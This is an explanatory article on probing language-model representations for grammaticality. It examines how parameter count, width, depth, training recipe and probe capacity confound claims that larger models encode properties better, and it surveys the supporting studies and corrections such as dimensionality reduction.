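# Do larger language models encode a property better? Model size as a confound in probing comparisons

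## What is compared when language models of different size are probed

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model's internal numbers carry. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words in text. While processing a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers, called a representation, for every word. A researcher collects representations of many sentences, labels each sentence for some property, such as whether it is grammatical, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the numbers. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, the researcher concludes that the representation encodes the property.

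Probes usually score higher on larger models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (Li and Kim, 2026) probed 25 released models and tested each probe on 67 sets of English sentences. On the smallest model, Pythia-14M, the probe clearly beat one trained on shuffled labels in 13.4% of the sets. On the largest, Qwen3-14B, which has about a thousand times as many trained weights, it did so in 94.0%. These two models also come from different developers, who trained them on different text, and the probe receives a longer list of numbers from the larger one. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that large models encode grammar better, or how much of the difference is due to size.

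### How a probing experiment runs

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers, because a researcher can place them at many points in a network and take readings without affecting it. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the probe. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov writes the probe's score as a function of the probe, the model, the data that trained the model, and the labelled data that trains and tests the probe. A comparison of model sizes should change only the model, but most also change at least one of the other three.

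Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). The model looks up a starting vector for each token in an embedding table and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, giving more weight to the relevant ones. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. The vectors usually have the same length at every layer. This length is the model's width, or hidden size, and the number of layers is its depth.

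Transformers differ in which tokens the attention step can reach. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, so each token's vector draws on the words on both sides of it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) explain in *BERT* that the GPT models are decoders, where a token's vector draws only on what comes before it. Encoders are trained to fill in masked words, while decoders are trained to predict the next word.

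Mosbach, Degaetano-Ortlieb and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Linguistic Knowledge in Masked Language Models*, ran a typical experiment on encoders to test whether BERT's representations separate correct relative clauses from faulty ones. They took sentences from American fiction and altered many of them by rule. For example, "Two people who I loved very much have left me" becomes ungrammatical if "who" is replaced with "which", but stays grammatical if the pronoun is left out. They used 42,720 sentences for training and 5,340 for testing. Half the sentences in each set were grammatical, so random guessing would score 50%.

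The sentence about the two people goes into the frozen BERT-base, the smaller of the two main BERT models. It has 12 layers and a width of 768, which means that each layer gives every token a vector of 768 numbers. At a given layer, the researchers average these vectors over the tokens to get one vector, h, for the sentence. The probe is a logistic regression with 768 weights, w, and a constant, b. It computes w·h + b and classes the sentence as grammatical if the result is above zero. Training fits these 769 values to the labels of the training sentences. The researchers then run the probe on the held-out sentences and count the correct answers. They repeated this with a new probe at every layer, and the probe at the best layer of BERT-base classed 84.6% of the held-out sentences correctly.

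A crude rule that uses no language model and classes a sentence as grammatical whenever it contains "who", "which" or "that" scored 73.7% on the same test. A probe on BERT's starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, scored 79.7%. The best BERT probe was right only 47.9% of the time on sentences where "who" had wrongly replaced "which". Mosbach and colleagues trace this to the training set, in which most sentences with "who" were grammatical, so a probe could do well by treating the word itself as a sign of grammaticality. Part of a probe's score therefore reflects patterns in the labelled sentences.

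Studies of decoders have to use the last token's vector instead, since only that token comes after the rest of the sentence. Li and Kim use the vector of the closing punctuation mark, at the final layer. Their probe is simpler than a logistic regression: it is the direction found by subtracting the average vector of the ungrammatical training sentences from that of the grammatical ones. For most of their tests, 1,600 training sentences are enough. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the last token, but with a logistic regression at whichever layer does best on a separate development set. The probe is trained on sentences corrupted by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and tested on human-compiled grammar benchmarks.

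The choice of layer affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Wang and colleagues found that middle layers generally did best, and Li and Kim, who did not tune the layer, note that the choice can change accuracy substantially. So a rule like "always use the final layer" seems fair but may underestimate some models more than others.

### Parameter count, width and depth

By the size of a model, researchers usually mean its parameter count, the number of weights that training sets. For a standard transformer, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the approximation

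parameters ≈ 12 × depth × width²

plus the embedding table. The 12 comes from the two steps inside a layer. Attention uses four square matrices of width × width weights. The feed-forward step stretches each vector to four times its width and then shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 4 × width² weights, or eight more squares. The embedding table adds one vector for every entry in the vocabulary.

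BERT-base has 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million, parameters in its layers. Its vocabulary has 30,000 entries, so the embedding table adds 30,000 × 768, or 23 million, for a total of 108 million. BERT-large, with 24 layers and a width of 1,024, has 302 million parameters in its layers and 31 million in its embedding table. Devlin and colleagues report rounded totals of 110 and 340 million for the two models. The table below compares them with a third model, using counts published in *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

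| Model | Depth | Width | Layer weights by the formula | Embedding weights | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 768 | 85M | 23M | 108M |
| BERT-large | 24 | 1,024 | 302M | 31M | 334M |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 (shared) | 4,096 | 201M | 4M | 235M |

BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT-base, and it gives the probe a third more inputs and twice as many layers to choose from. In ordinary designs, parameter count, width (the number of inputs to the probe) and depth rise together. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024), for instance, follows earlier practice in setting the width at 512 for models of up to 50 million parameters (not counting the vocabulary) and at 4,096 for models of 5 to 10 billion.

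Depth and width do not have to rise together. Kaplan and colleagues report that a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 had a loss, or prediction error, within 3% of that of a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. By the formula, both have between 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters. A probe on the shallower model would still receive 2.7 times as many inputs.

ALBERT-xxlarge has 30% fewer parameters than BERT-large but is four times as wide, so whether it is the larger model depends on how size is measured. Lan and colleagues reuse the same weights in every layer, so adding layers does not increase the parameter count, and they also shrink the embedding table. (The formula is less accurate here and underestimates the count by about 30 million.) Twelve separate layers of ALBERT-xxlarge's width would need about 2.4 billion weights. Mosbach and colleagues also probed the model and warned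 that its extra width meant its score was not directly comparable with the others.

Many recent large models have two parameter counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) therefore distinguishes the total count from the active count, which includes only the weights used for a given token. The smaller of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 284 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones, while the larger has 1.6 trillion and 49 billion. The larger model is thus 5.6 times the size of the smaller by total count and 3.8 times by active count.

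The counts can diverge much more than that. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) lists a series of small models that all have 5 layers and a width of 240, so a probe would get 240 inputs from each. As the number of experts grows, the total parameter count outside the embedding table rises from 4.6 million to 222.3 million, a factor of 48, while the active count stays at 4.6 million. With the embedding table included, the total rises from 52.7 million to 270.5 million, a factor of only about five. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out, while the later and equally influential Chinchilla study counted all parameters. A claim that accuracy rises by a given number of points per tenfold increase in parameters is therefore hard to interpret unless it is clear which parameters were counted.

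Even a model's width has become harder to define. In DeepSeek-V4, the stream of numbers passed between layers is several times as wide as the vector each layer takes in. To probe "the representation at layer 20" of such a model, a researcher has to choose one of the two.

### What "encodes better" can mean

Suppose the probe does score higher on the larger model. The phrase "encodes the property better" could then stand for any of three claims.

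The claim that a larger model encodes a property better can mean that its representation contains more information about the property, so someone with unlimited skill and time could recover it more reliably from the larger model's vector. It can also mean that the property is easier to extract, so a given kind of probe, with a given amount of labelled data, reads it more accurately. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code for the same picture. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to escape.

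They also measured the difference in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the error of linear probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The error fell because the information became easier to extract. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier ones, since each layer works only from the output of the previous one. The same can happen with words. A vector that only identifies the word "cabinets" is enough to determine its last letter, given a dictionary, but a linear probe might still fail to find the letter. If a linear probe succeeds on a larger model's vector, the gain is in extractability.

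A simple probe's accuracy measures how extractable a property is, so it always depends on the probe and its training data. A property that a probe fails to detect when trained on 1,600 labelled sentences may be detectable with 42,720. Belinkov similarly concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that good controls can support relative claims about how extractable a property is.

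The remaining claim is that the larger model uses the property more when it predicts text. Probe accuracy alone cannot show whether this is true, because researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and the probe may pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's output. Millière distinguishes probing from two approaches that give more direct evidence of use. Behavioural studies test what a model does, for example whether it gives "The farmer near the parents smiles" a higher probability than the same sentence with "smile". Interventional studies change the model's internal numbers and test whether its output changes.

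### How size can reach the probe's score

If a probe scores 80% on a small model and 90% on a large one, that gap in accuracy can also arise in different ways.

The large model may have learned more. Its additional weights may have allowed training to produce representations that separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more cleanly. This is what people mean when they say that larger models encode a property better, so a comparison need not correct for it. Confirming the effect requires comparing models that differ in size and as little else as possible, and determining which sense of "better" applies.

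The gap may also be a measurement artefact. A linear probe has 769 parameters on BERT-base and 4,097 on a model of width 4,096. The extra inputs give the probe more to combine, but also more chances to fit accidents of the training sentences, and Alain and Bengio warn that we learn nothing about the model from a probe that merely overfits. A deeper model also has more layers from which to report the best score. Chance alone adds little to that score. If all layers were equally good and their errors independent, going from 13 readings to 25 would raise the best score by roughly 0.15 percentage points on a test of 5,340 sentences, and by about half a point on a test of 400. The larger concern is that layers differ, so a deeper model is more likely to have one that suits the probe.

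Researchers can correct for an artefact by changing the measurement. They can reduce all vectors to the same number of dimensions, choose the layer in advance, or check how well the probe does on meaningless labels. These methods work on released models without retraining them, but they can overcorrect. If a large model spreads a property over many dimensions, a probe that receives only some of them will miss part of what the model learned.

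Finally, the cause may be a confounder, which affects probe accuracy and happens to vary with size. Training data is the obvious candidate. RoBERTa-base, a successor to BERT, has 125 million parameters to BERT-base's 110 million, and Mosbach and colleagues' probe scored 85.5% on it, 0.9 points higher than on BERT-base. Size is a poor explanation for this difference because the two models have the same width and depth, and RoBERTa's additional parameters are in its larger vocabulary table. Its developers also used more training data and dropped one of BERT's two training tasks.

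Release date also matters, because training recipes improve. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs on par with the older V4-Pro while activating at most 16 billion parameters per token, compared with V4-Pro's 49 billion, and attributes this partly to a more diverse training corpus. These are benchmark results, not probe scores, but a recipe that can make up for a threefold difference in active parameters could plausibly change a probe score by a few points. If the larger models in a sample also tend to be newer, the effect of a better recipe will look like an effect of size.

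Changing the probe cannot fix this, because the larger model does encode the property better and the mistake is in attributing that to its size. Researchers can instead compare several sizes from one model family, meaning models released together with a shared recipe, or models trained for the purpose on identical data. Belinkov asks for comparisons of the second type and found few of them. Staying within a family does not remove the artefact, since the larger models are usually wider and deeper as well, which gives the probe more inputs as size increases. Researchers can also trim every vector to the same length and still be comparing an old small model with a new large one.

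## Why a wider representation can raise or lower probe accuracy by itself

However wide a representation is, it can't hold more information about a sentence's grammaticality than the words do. The model computes the representation from those words, using weights that are the same for every sentence and so add no information about this one. Similarly, a network's later layers can't hold more information about the sentence than its earlier ones. A vector of 4,096 numbers has more room than a vector of 768, but it doesn't necessarily hold more information about a property of the sentence.

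### Why extractability is the quantity at issue

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this argument precise. They define the information that a representation R gives about a property T as

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is an observer's uncertainty about the property, in bits, before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the sentences are grammatical, H(T) is 1 bit, and a representation from which the observer can always tell whether a sentence is grammatical provides that full bit of information.

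By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a sentence S can increase the information about T, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues assume that the model never gives two different sentences the same representation. With unlimited computing power, one could then recover the sentence from its representation, so the two quantities are equal. Under this assumption, a model with 70 million parameters and one with 70 billion hold the same amount of information about grammaticality.

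The assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, so two sentences are very unlikely to share exactly the same vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues the same for the hidden states of decoders, and cites a proof that untrained transformers also almost surely map different inputs to different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues ignore rounding, but it is unlikely to matter much for a single sentence. At 16 bits per number, a vector of width 768 holds 12,288 bits, while 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 need only about 300.

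A probe's score can be a poor estimate of this kind of information. Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages from either multilingual BERT or fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's vector for a word is enough to identify the word, so in theory it must hold at least as much information as fastText's. Yet the probes showed no gain from BERT in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, uncertainty about the part of speech fell from 3.03 bits to 0.36 with BERT and to 0.23 with fastText. The researchers had trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best, and they attributed the result to limited training data. They concluded that probing should focus on how easy a property is to extract, and that the field had hardly tried to define ease of extraction.

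They named one possible exception. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of allowed predictors, for example all linear probes. A predictor assigns a probability to each label, and its surprise is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can reach when it receives R, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can reach without R. The usable information is the difference:

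I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary information. If V contains only linear functions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is proportional to R², the share of the variance that a linear regression explains. Suppose a probe on a balanced grammaticality test always gives its chosen label a probability equal to its accuracy. At 80% accuracy the probe extracts 0.28 of the 1 bit available, and at 90% it extracts 0.53 bits.

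Computation can make existing information more usable without creating any new information, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion, which is more useful than its raw code, and Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. A larger model may likewise make information about grammaticality more usable, which is what "extractability" means when the probe belongs to V.

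The definition takes the best predictor in V, as if the researcher had unlimited labelled sentences. In that ideal case additional inputs never hurt, because the probe can give useless ones a weight of zero. A real probe has to estimate its weights from a limited sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for linear predictors with capped weights. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the squared length of the vectors, but has no separate term for width. That helps less than it might seem to, since a vector with twice as many numbers on the same scale also has twice the squared length. (Description-length probing builds the amount of labelled data into the measure itself.)

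### How many labellings a probe can fit

Suppose a researcher labels 2,000 sentences by flipping a coin for each. There is nothing to learn, but a probe with enough inputs can still get every training label right. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this happens. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates the theorem. Of the 2^N ways to label N points in d dimensions, the number that a plane through the origin can separate is

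2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The points must be in general position, which means that no d of them lie in a common plane through the origin. For four points in two dimensions the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 labellings.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the count by adding one point to a set that a plane already separates. If some separating plane can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly can give the point either label, so the old labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives only one, because the new point's label is fixed. Planes that must pass through a given point have one less dimension to move in, so the count for N + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for N points in d dimensions plus the count for N points in d − 1 dimensions.

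For 2,000 sentences, the share of separable labellings equals the probability that 1,999 coin flips give at most d − 1 heads. The expected number of heads is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 22. At width 768 the flips would have to give at most 767 heads, which is more than ten standard deviations below the average and has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵. At width 1,024 they may give up to 1,023, and the probability is 0.86. Going from BERT-base to BERT-large therefore takes a probe from practically never fitting random labels to usually fitting them perfectly. (The constant b in a logistic regression acts as one more dimension and changes little.)

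The probability that a plane can separate randomly labelled sentences is exactly one half when there are twice as many sentences as dimensions. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that the change in this probability approaches a sudden step as the number of dimensions increases. The step comes at 1,536 sentences for a width of 768 and at 8,192 for a width of 4,096. Mosbach and colleagues trained on 42,720 sentences, so a linear probe could not have fitted random labels even on the widest model they probed. With Li and Kim's 1,600 sentences, the step comes at a width of 800, though their probe doesn't search for a separating plane.

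A representation's width can overstate this capacity. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that general position usually fails for data with low-dimensional structure, and they derive counts that take the structure into account. If a model's 4,096-dimensional vectors for a set of sentences all lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, a linear probe could fit random labels for about 1,000 sentences, and the other 3,596 dimensions would not raise that number. Two models with very different widths can therefore have similar capacity by Cover's count.

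All of this concerns the training sentences. If the labels of new sentences are also coin flips, a probe will score 50% on them at any width, however well it fits the training set. Extra capacity does not necessarily help with a real property either. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports results for probes that predict whether a word is singular or plural from the 512-number vectors of Pythia-70M. A linear probe with 513 parameters reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919. A quadratic probe, which also takes the product of every pair of numbers as input, had 131,841 parameters and reached 0.917.

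A wider vector can raise accuracy on new sentences when the representation does encode the property. Suppose that every dimension separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences very slightly, with class averages 0.06 standard deviations apart, and that the dimensions vary independently. Given plenty of labelled data, the best linear probe would score about 80% with 768 dimensions and 97% with 4,096. The probe does better on the wider model because it averages out more noise, even though no single dimension is more informative. In real models the dimensions are correlated, so the gain would be smaller.

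A wide network also computes many functions of its input, and some combination of them may happen to match the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) uses a classical result to show that, with enough width, a linear probe can read almost any smooth target from random features. In a simulation with two hidden coordinates, a linear probe recovered them from a network with random weights as well as from a trained one once the width reached about 100. Language has far more than two coordinates, so this width doesn't carry over, but the possibility that random features are enough is a reason to probe random encoders for comparison.

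Extra inputs can also make it easier for a probe to identify individual words. If certain words tend to occur with certain labels in both the training and the test sentences, as "who" partly did in Mosbach and colleagues' data, a probe that has learned those words will score higher on the test without having learned the property.

Whether the averaging effect is an artefact depends on the question being asked. The property is easier to extract from the wider vector, so someone who only wants a good detector can rely on the higher score. But the score isn't enough to conclude that the larger model learned more about grammar in training, because an untrained wide network can benefit from averaging in the same way.

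### When extra dimensions add error

Every additional dimension also gives the probe another weight to estimate from noisy examples. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect on the probe's error exactly for a simplified version of pretraining and probing. They replace pretraining with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which unlabelled data vary most, and keep the top m directions, so m is the width of the representation. They replace probing with linear regression on n labelled examples, where each label is a weighted sum of the original inputs plus random noise. In the main version of the model, the data vary equally in every direction except one, which has extra variance.

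The probe's error then has several parts. The regression misses some of the signal for want of examples, and some signal from the discarded directions leaks into the retained ones and misleads it, although this leak was small in the cases they plotted. The remaining part is variance, the error from fitting noise. Its size is the noise in the labels, plus any unrecoverable signal that behaves like noise, multiplied by

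min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|, where γ = m / n

This factor is small when there are many more examples than dimensions, because the noise averages out. It becomes infinite when the two numbers are equal. Exactly one set of weights then reproduces all the training labels, including their noise, and those weights are usually very large on directions that barely vary in the training set. A new sentence that differs from the training examples along those directions gets a prediction that is far off. With more dimensions than examples, many sets of weights fit perfectly, the regression uses the smallest, and the variance falls again. Statisticians call this pattern double descent.

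The table gives the factor for several widths. The column with a penalty uses the paper's formula for ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. Its values are for a penalty strength of 0.1 and data that vary equally in all directions.

| Width | 1,600 examples | 1,600 examples, with penalty | 42,720 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
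| 1,536 | 24 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 2,560 | 1.7 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 4,096 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

With 1,600 examples and no penalty, a representation of width 1,536 has 13 times the variance of one of width 1,024 and 37 times that of one of width 4,096. These ratios don't depend on what the models learned. With 42,720 examples, the factor rises steadily with width but would rarely be large enough to decide a comparison.

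The low figure for width 4,096 comes with a drawback, because 1,600 examples can't determine 4,096 weights. In Njaradi and colleagues' model, the regression recovers only 1/γ, or 39%, of a signal that lies in the ordinary directions. It recovers 76% of a signal that lies along the high-variance direction, if that direction has five times the variance of the others. So a very wide representation can score well on a small labelled set when the property is among the main things that vary in it, and badly when the property is a minor detail, though more examples help. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe on activations of width 5,376 whose score on a control task, a check of the probe's sensitivity, rose from 0.394 with about 218 training cases to 0.752 with 852. The width didn't change, and a researcher who stopped at 218 cases could easily have attributed the low score to the model.

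*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) may contain an example of the peak. The study probed several embedding models, including three Qwen3 models, for the proficiency of language learners, using 6,049 of their essays. A fifth were held out, which left about 4,840 for training. The Qwen3 models have 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and widths of 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096, so the variance factor would be 0.27, 1.1 and 5.5. The best probes generally improved with model size, but averaged over all probes and layers, the 4-billion model scored higher than the 8-billion one. This seemed to be due to the linear regression probe, which did unusually badly on the largest model. Without that probe, the 8-billion model led by 0.002. The formula predicts that an unpenalised regression would do worse on the 8-billion model than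 on the 4-billion one, but a peak is only one possible explanation, and the difference between the two models was not significant at most layers.

Regularisation, meaning any rule that discourages large weights, removes most of this problem. In the table, a mild ridge penalty reduces the factor at width 1,536 from 24 to 1.1. The penalty also shrinks the weights that carry real signal, so researchers have to tune it. Wang and colleagues used the development set to choose the penalty strength for their grammaticality probes. Li and Kim's method of subtracting averages has no peak, because it never solves for the weights jointly. The problem described by the formula mainly affects linear regressions without a penalty and logistic regressions with a very weak one.

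The other remedy is to give the probe fewer dimensions. Njaradi and colleagues find that compression helps when pretraining data are plentiful and labelled examples are scarce, which they consider the usual situation today. With little pretraining data, PCA can't reliably find the useful directions, so keeping all the dimensions is safer. With many labelled examples, the regression can use nearly all of them. Compression also helps more when the labels are noisy or the property lines up with the high-variance direction.

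Their formulas give the number of labelled examples at which dropping the weakest dimensions stops lowering the error. With unlimited pretraining data, a width of 1,024, a signal nine times as strong as the noise, and three quarters of the signal along the high-variance direction, that number is 1,480. If the signal is only 1.8 times as strong as the noise, it rises to 3,300. A ridge penalty makes dropping dimensions useful in fewer cases, because the two methods have partly the same effect.

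Njaradi and colleagues also checked these predictions on pretrained language models. They took ten training checkpoints of Pythia-70M (width 512) and reduced each final-layer vector to between 2 and 512 principal components. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using between 100 and 67,349 labelled sentences. With 2,000 sentences, an intermediate number of components worked best, and the checkpoints with more training benefited from stronger compression. With the largest training sets, accuracy kept rising up to the full width. With only about 100 sentences, the best number of components was high again and varied between runs.

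They repeated the experiment on nine language tasks and added a larger model, Pythia-410M. When they replaced 80% of the training labels with random ones, the best number of components fell on average from 185 to 99 in the smaller model and from 321 to 147 in the larger. The best number varied even more between tasks. It averaged 17 of 512 components in the smaller model and 65 of 1,024 in the larger for judging whether sentences are linguistically acceptable, compared with 364 and 672 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A probe of grammaticality may therefore do better with a small part of the vector, at least when labels are limited.

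This is good evidence that the number of dimensions matters in real models, but it is only a loose test of the theory. The probes minimised a classification loss with a slight penalty and early stopping, so they would not show the sharp peak seen in plain regression. The report that compression always matched or beat the full vector is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the number of components using the same validation accuracy that they reported. They also varied the number of components within each model, where each added component carries less variance than the last. When one model is wider than another, its extra dimensions need not be the least important ones.

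Width can therefore bias the comparison in either direction, and the direction may depend on the number of labelled examples. For example, an unpenalised regression trained on 1,100 examples has a variance factor of 13 for a model of width 1,024 and 0.37 for a model of width 4,096. With 4,200 examples, the factors are 0.32 and 39. If variance dominated the error, the wider model would appear to encode the property better with 1,100 examples and worse with 4,200.

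## Experiments that change width alone, and corrections to the probe

Widening a representation without further training is one way to test how width affects a probe's score. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) multiplied pretrained 300-dimensional word vectors by a random matrix to expand them to 4,096 dimensions. They then pooled the expanded vectors in each sentence into one vector and trained only a logistic regression classifier on the result.

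On a test that asks what type of answer a question calls for, random widening raised accuracy from 81.5% for the plain average of the 300-number vectors to 88.8%. InferSent, an encoder of the same width as the random one, trained on a large set of labelled sentence pairs, scored 90.8%. Random widening thus closed 7.3 points of the 9.3-point gap between the plain average and the trained encoder. Over ten tasks, InferSent beat the best of three random encoders by only 1.7 points on average.

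The question-type test was the most favourable case. On five tests of sentiment and opinion, the random projection gained between 0.1 and 1.8 points, and on one test of sentence similarity it lost 2.0. The pooling method also matters. If the stretched vectors are averaged, all 4,096 numbers are weighted sums of the original 300, so a linear classifier can draw no boundary that it couldn't draw before. Taking the maximum across words at each vector position produces new features. Wieting and Kiela allowed both methods.

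They also ran a set of probing tasks, which give a better idea of what the extra width helps with. The table includes an echo state network, which processes the words in order but has random, untrained weights.

| Property (accuracy in %) | Plain average, 300 | Random projection, 4,096 | Echo state network, 4,096 | InferSent, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
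| Top-level phrase structure | 62.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| Number of the subject | 78.0 | 81.5 | 82.3 | 84.8 |
| Tense of the main verb | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Whether two clauses have swapped places | 53.8 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 |
| Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 |

The random projection helped most on properties that can be predicted from the words alone. It didn't help detect swapped words, because pooling discards word order, but the untrained network beat InferSent on that task. A wider model's lead on a grammar test is therefore most suspect when certain words go with certain labels, and less suspect when the two classes contain the same words in a different order. Even in the second case, the model should be compared with an untrained network that has access to word order.

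More width did not always help. When Wieting and Kiela used a random projection to expand InferSent's vectors to 24,576 numbers, its score for judging how related two sentences are (a correlation times 100) fell from 88.5 to 79.5. The projection is exactly reversible, so it loses no information, and the classifier must have worked less well with the longer vectors.

Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, trained word vectors of several widths and averaged them over each sentence. Each additional dimension improved accuracy less than the one before. At equal width, two sentence encoders, USE (512 dimensions) and Sent2Vec (700), had little or no advantage over these averages. The experiment isolates width less cleanly than random projection does, because the wider word vectors were trained at that width and may have held more learned information.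 But it gives some reason to expect that going from 300 to 4,096 dimensions distorts a comparison more than going from 4,096 to 8,192.

### Two size comparisons with unequal widths

A larger model's higher probe score is hard to interpret when the model is also wider, as the ALBERT models show. Mosbach and colleagues found that their probe for faulty relative clauses scored 83.0% on ALBERT-base, which has 12 million parameters, and 93.8% on ALBERT-xxlarge, which has 235 million. They warned against comparing the two scores directly because ALBERT-xxlarge has a width of 4,096 and ALBERT-base only 768, and they left the effect of width to future work.

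In the paper's own tables, the probe scored 72.1% on the small model and 71.9% on the large one at layer 0, before any context enters. These similar scores are only weak evidence that width alone has no effect, because ALBERT makes its layer-0 vectors by projecting an embedding of 128 numbers to the model's full width. The vectors therefore vary in the same small number of dimensions in both models.

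The errors are more informative. A probe that had only got better at recognising words should still take "who" as a sign of grammaticality, and so fail on sentences where "who" wrongly replaces "which". On those sentences accuracy rose from 44.2% to 80.6%. Extra inputs could have contributed to the rise, but the random projections didn't produce this pattern, and the larger model had more likely learned something about relative clauses. This doesn't establish whether the cause was its parameter count, its width as a design choice or something else in its training.

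Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan probed Qwen3 models for learners' proficiency, and which model scored highest depended on which of five types of probe they used. The scores below are weighted kappas, averaged over the layers they tested, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 is agreement at chance level.

| Probe | 0.6B (width 1,024) | 4B (width 2,560) | 8B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
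| Linear regression | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.531 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.629 | 0.665 | 0.647 |
| Neural network, predicting a number | 0.603 | 0.675 | 0.658 |
| Logistic regression | 0.626 | 0.659 | 0.683 |
| Neural network, predicting a class | 0.650 | 0.674 | 0.694 |

The probes that treat proficiency as a scale do best on the 4-billion model, by a wide margin for linear regression, while the two that treat the levels as separate classes do best on the 8-billion model. The contrast is larger on essays from a corpus the researchers left out of training, where the linear regression's average fell from 0.401 to 0.323 to 0.248 as the models grew, while the classifying network's rose from 0.377 to 0.396 to 0.406.

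The linear regression did have a ridge penalty, of strength 1. Spread over about 4,840 training essays, that is about 0.0002 per essay, roughly 500 times weaker than the mild penalty of 0.1 that flattened the error peak in the previous section's table. If the models' activations vary on a similar scale to the data assumed there, the penalty would have made little difference, and the peak remains a plausible reason for the reversal. However, the peak doesn't explain why two of the other probes agree with the linear regression.

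### Cutting every vector to the same length

The most direct correction is to give every probe the same number of inputs, k. The researcher can keep each model's top k principal components or multiply every vector by a random matrix with k rows (a random projection). A linear probe then has k weights and a constant for every model, so the number of weights no longer favours or handicaps the wider model.

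A random projection can remove too much. In the earlier example, every dimension separates the classes very slightly, and the best probe scores 80% at width 768 and 97% at width 4,096. Randomly projecting the wider vectors down to 768 numbers keeps about 19% of the squared distance between the class averages, and accuracy falls to 80%. That is the desired result, because the whole lead came from averaging over more dimensions. But if another model of width 4,096 had learned to separate the classes just as well along a single direction, and the noise were equal in all directions, the projection would lower its accuracy to 80% too. A tie after random projection therefore doesn't show that the original lead was an artefact.

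Keeping only the top principal components preserves a direction that cleanly encodes a property only if the vectors vary a lot along it. This step may therefore remove the property from one model's vectors but not the other's, regardless of how well a probe could have read it from the full vectors. The best number of components, k, also differs between models, as it did between the two Pythia models that Njaradi and colleagues compared, so a single k may suit only one of them. Plotting accuracy against k for each model is safer. If the probe is more accurate on the larger model at every k, the number of inputs doesn't explain the difference.

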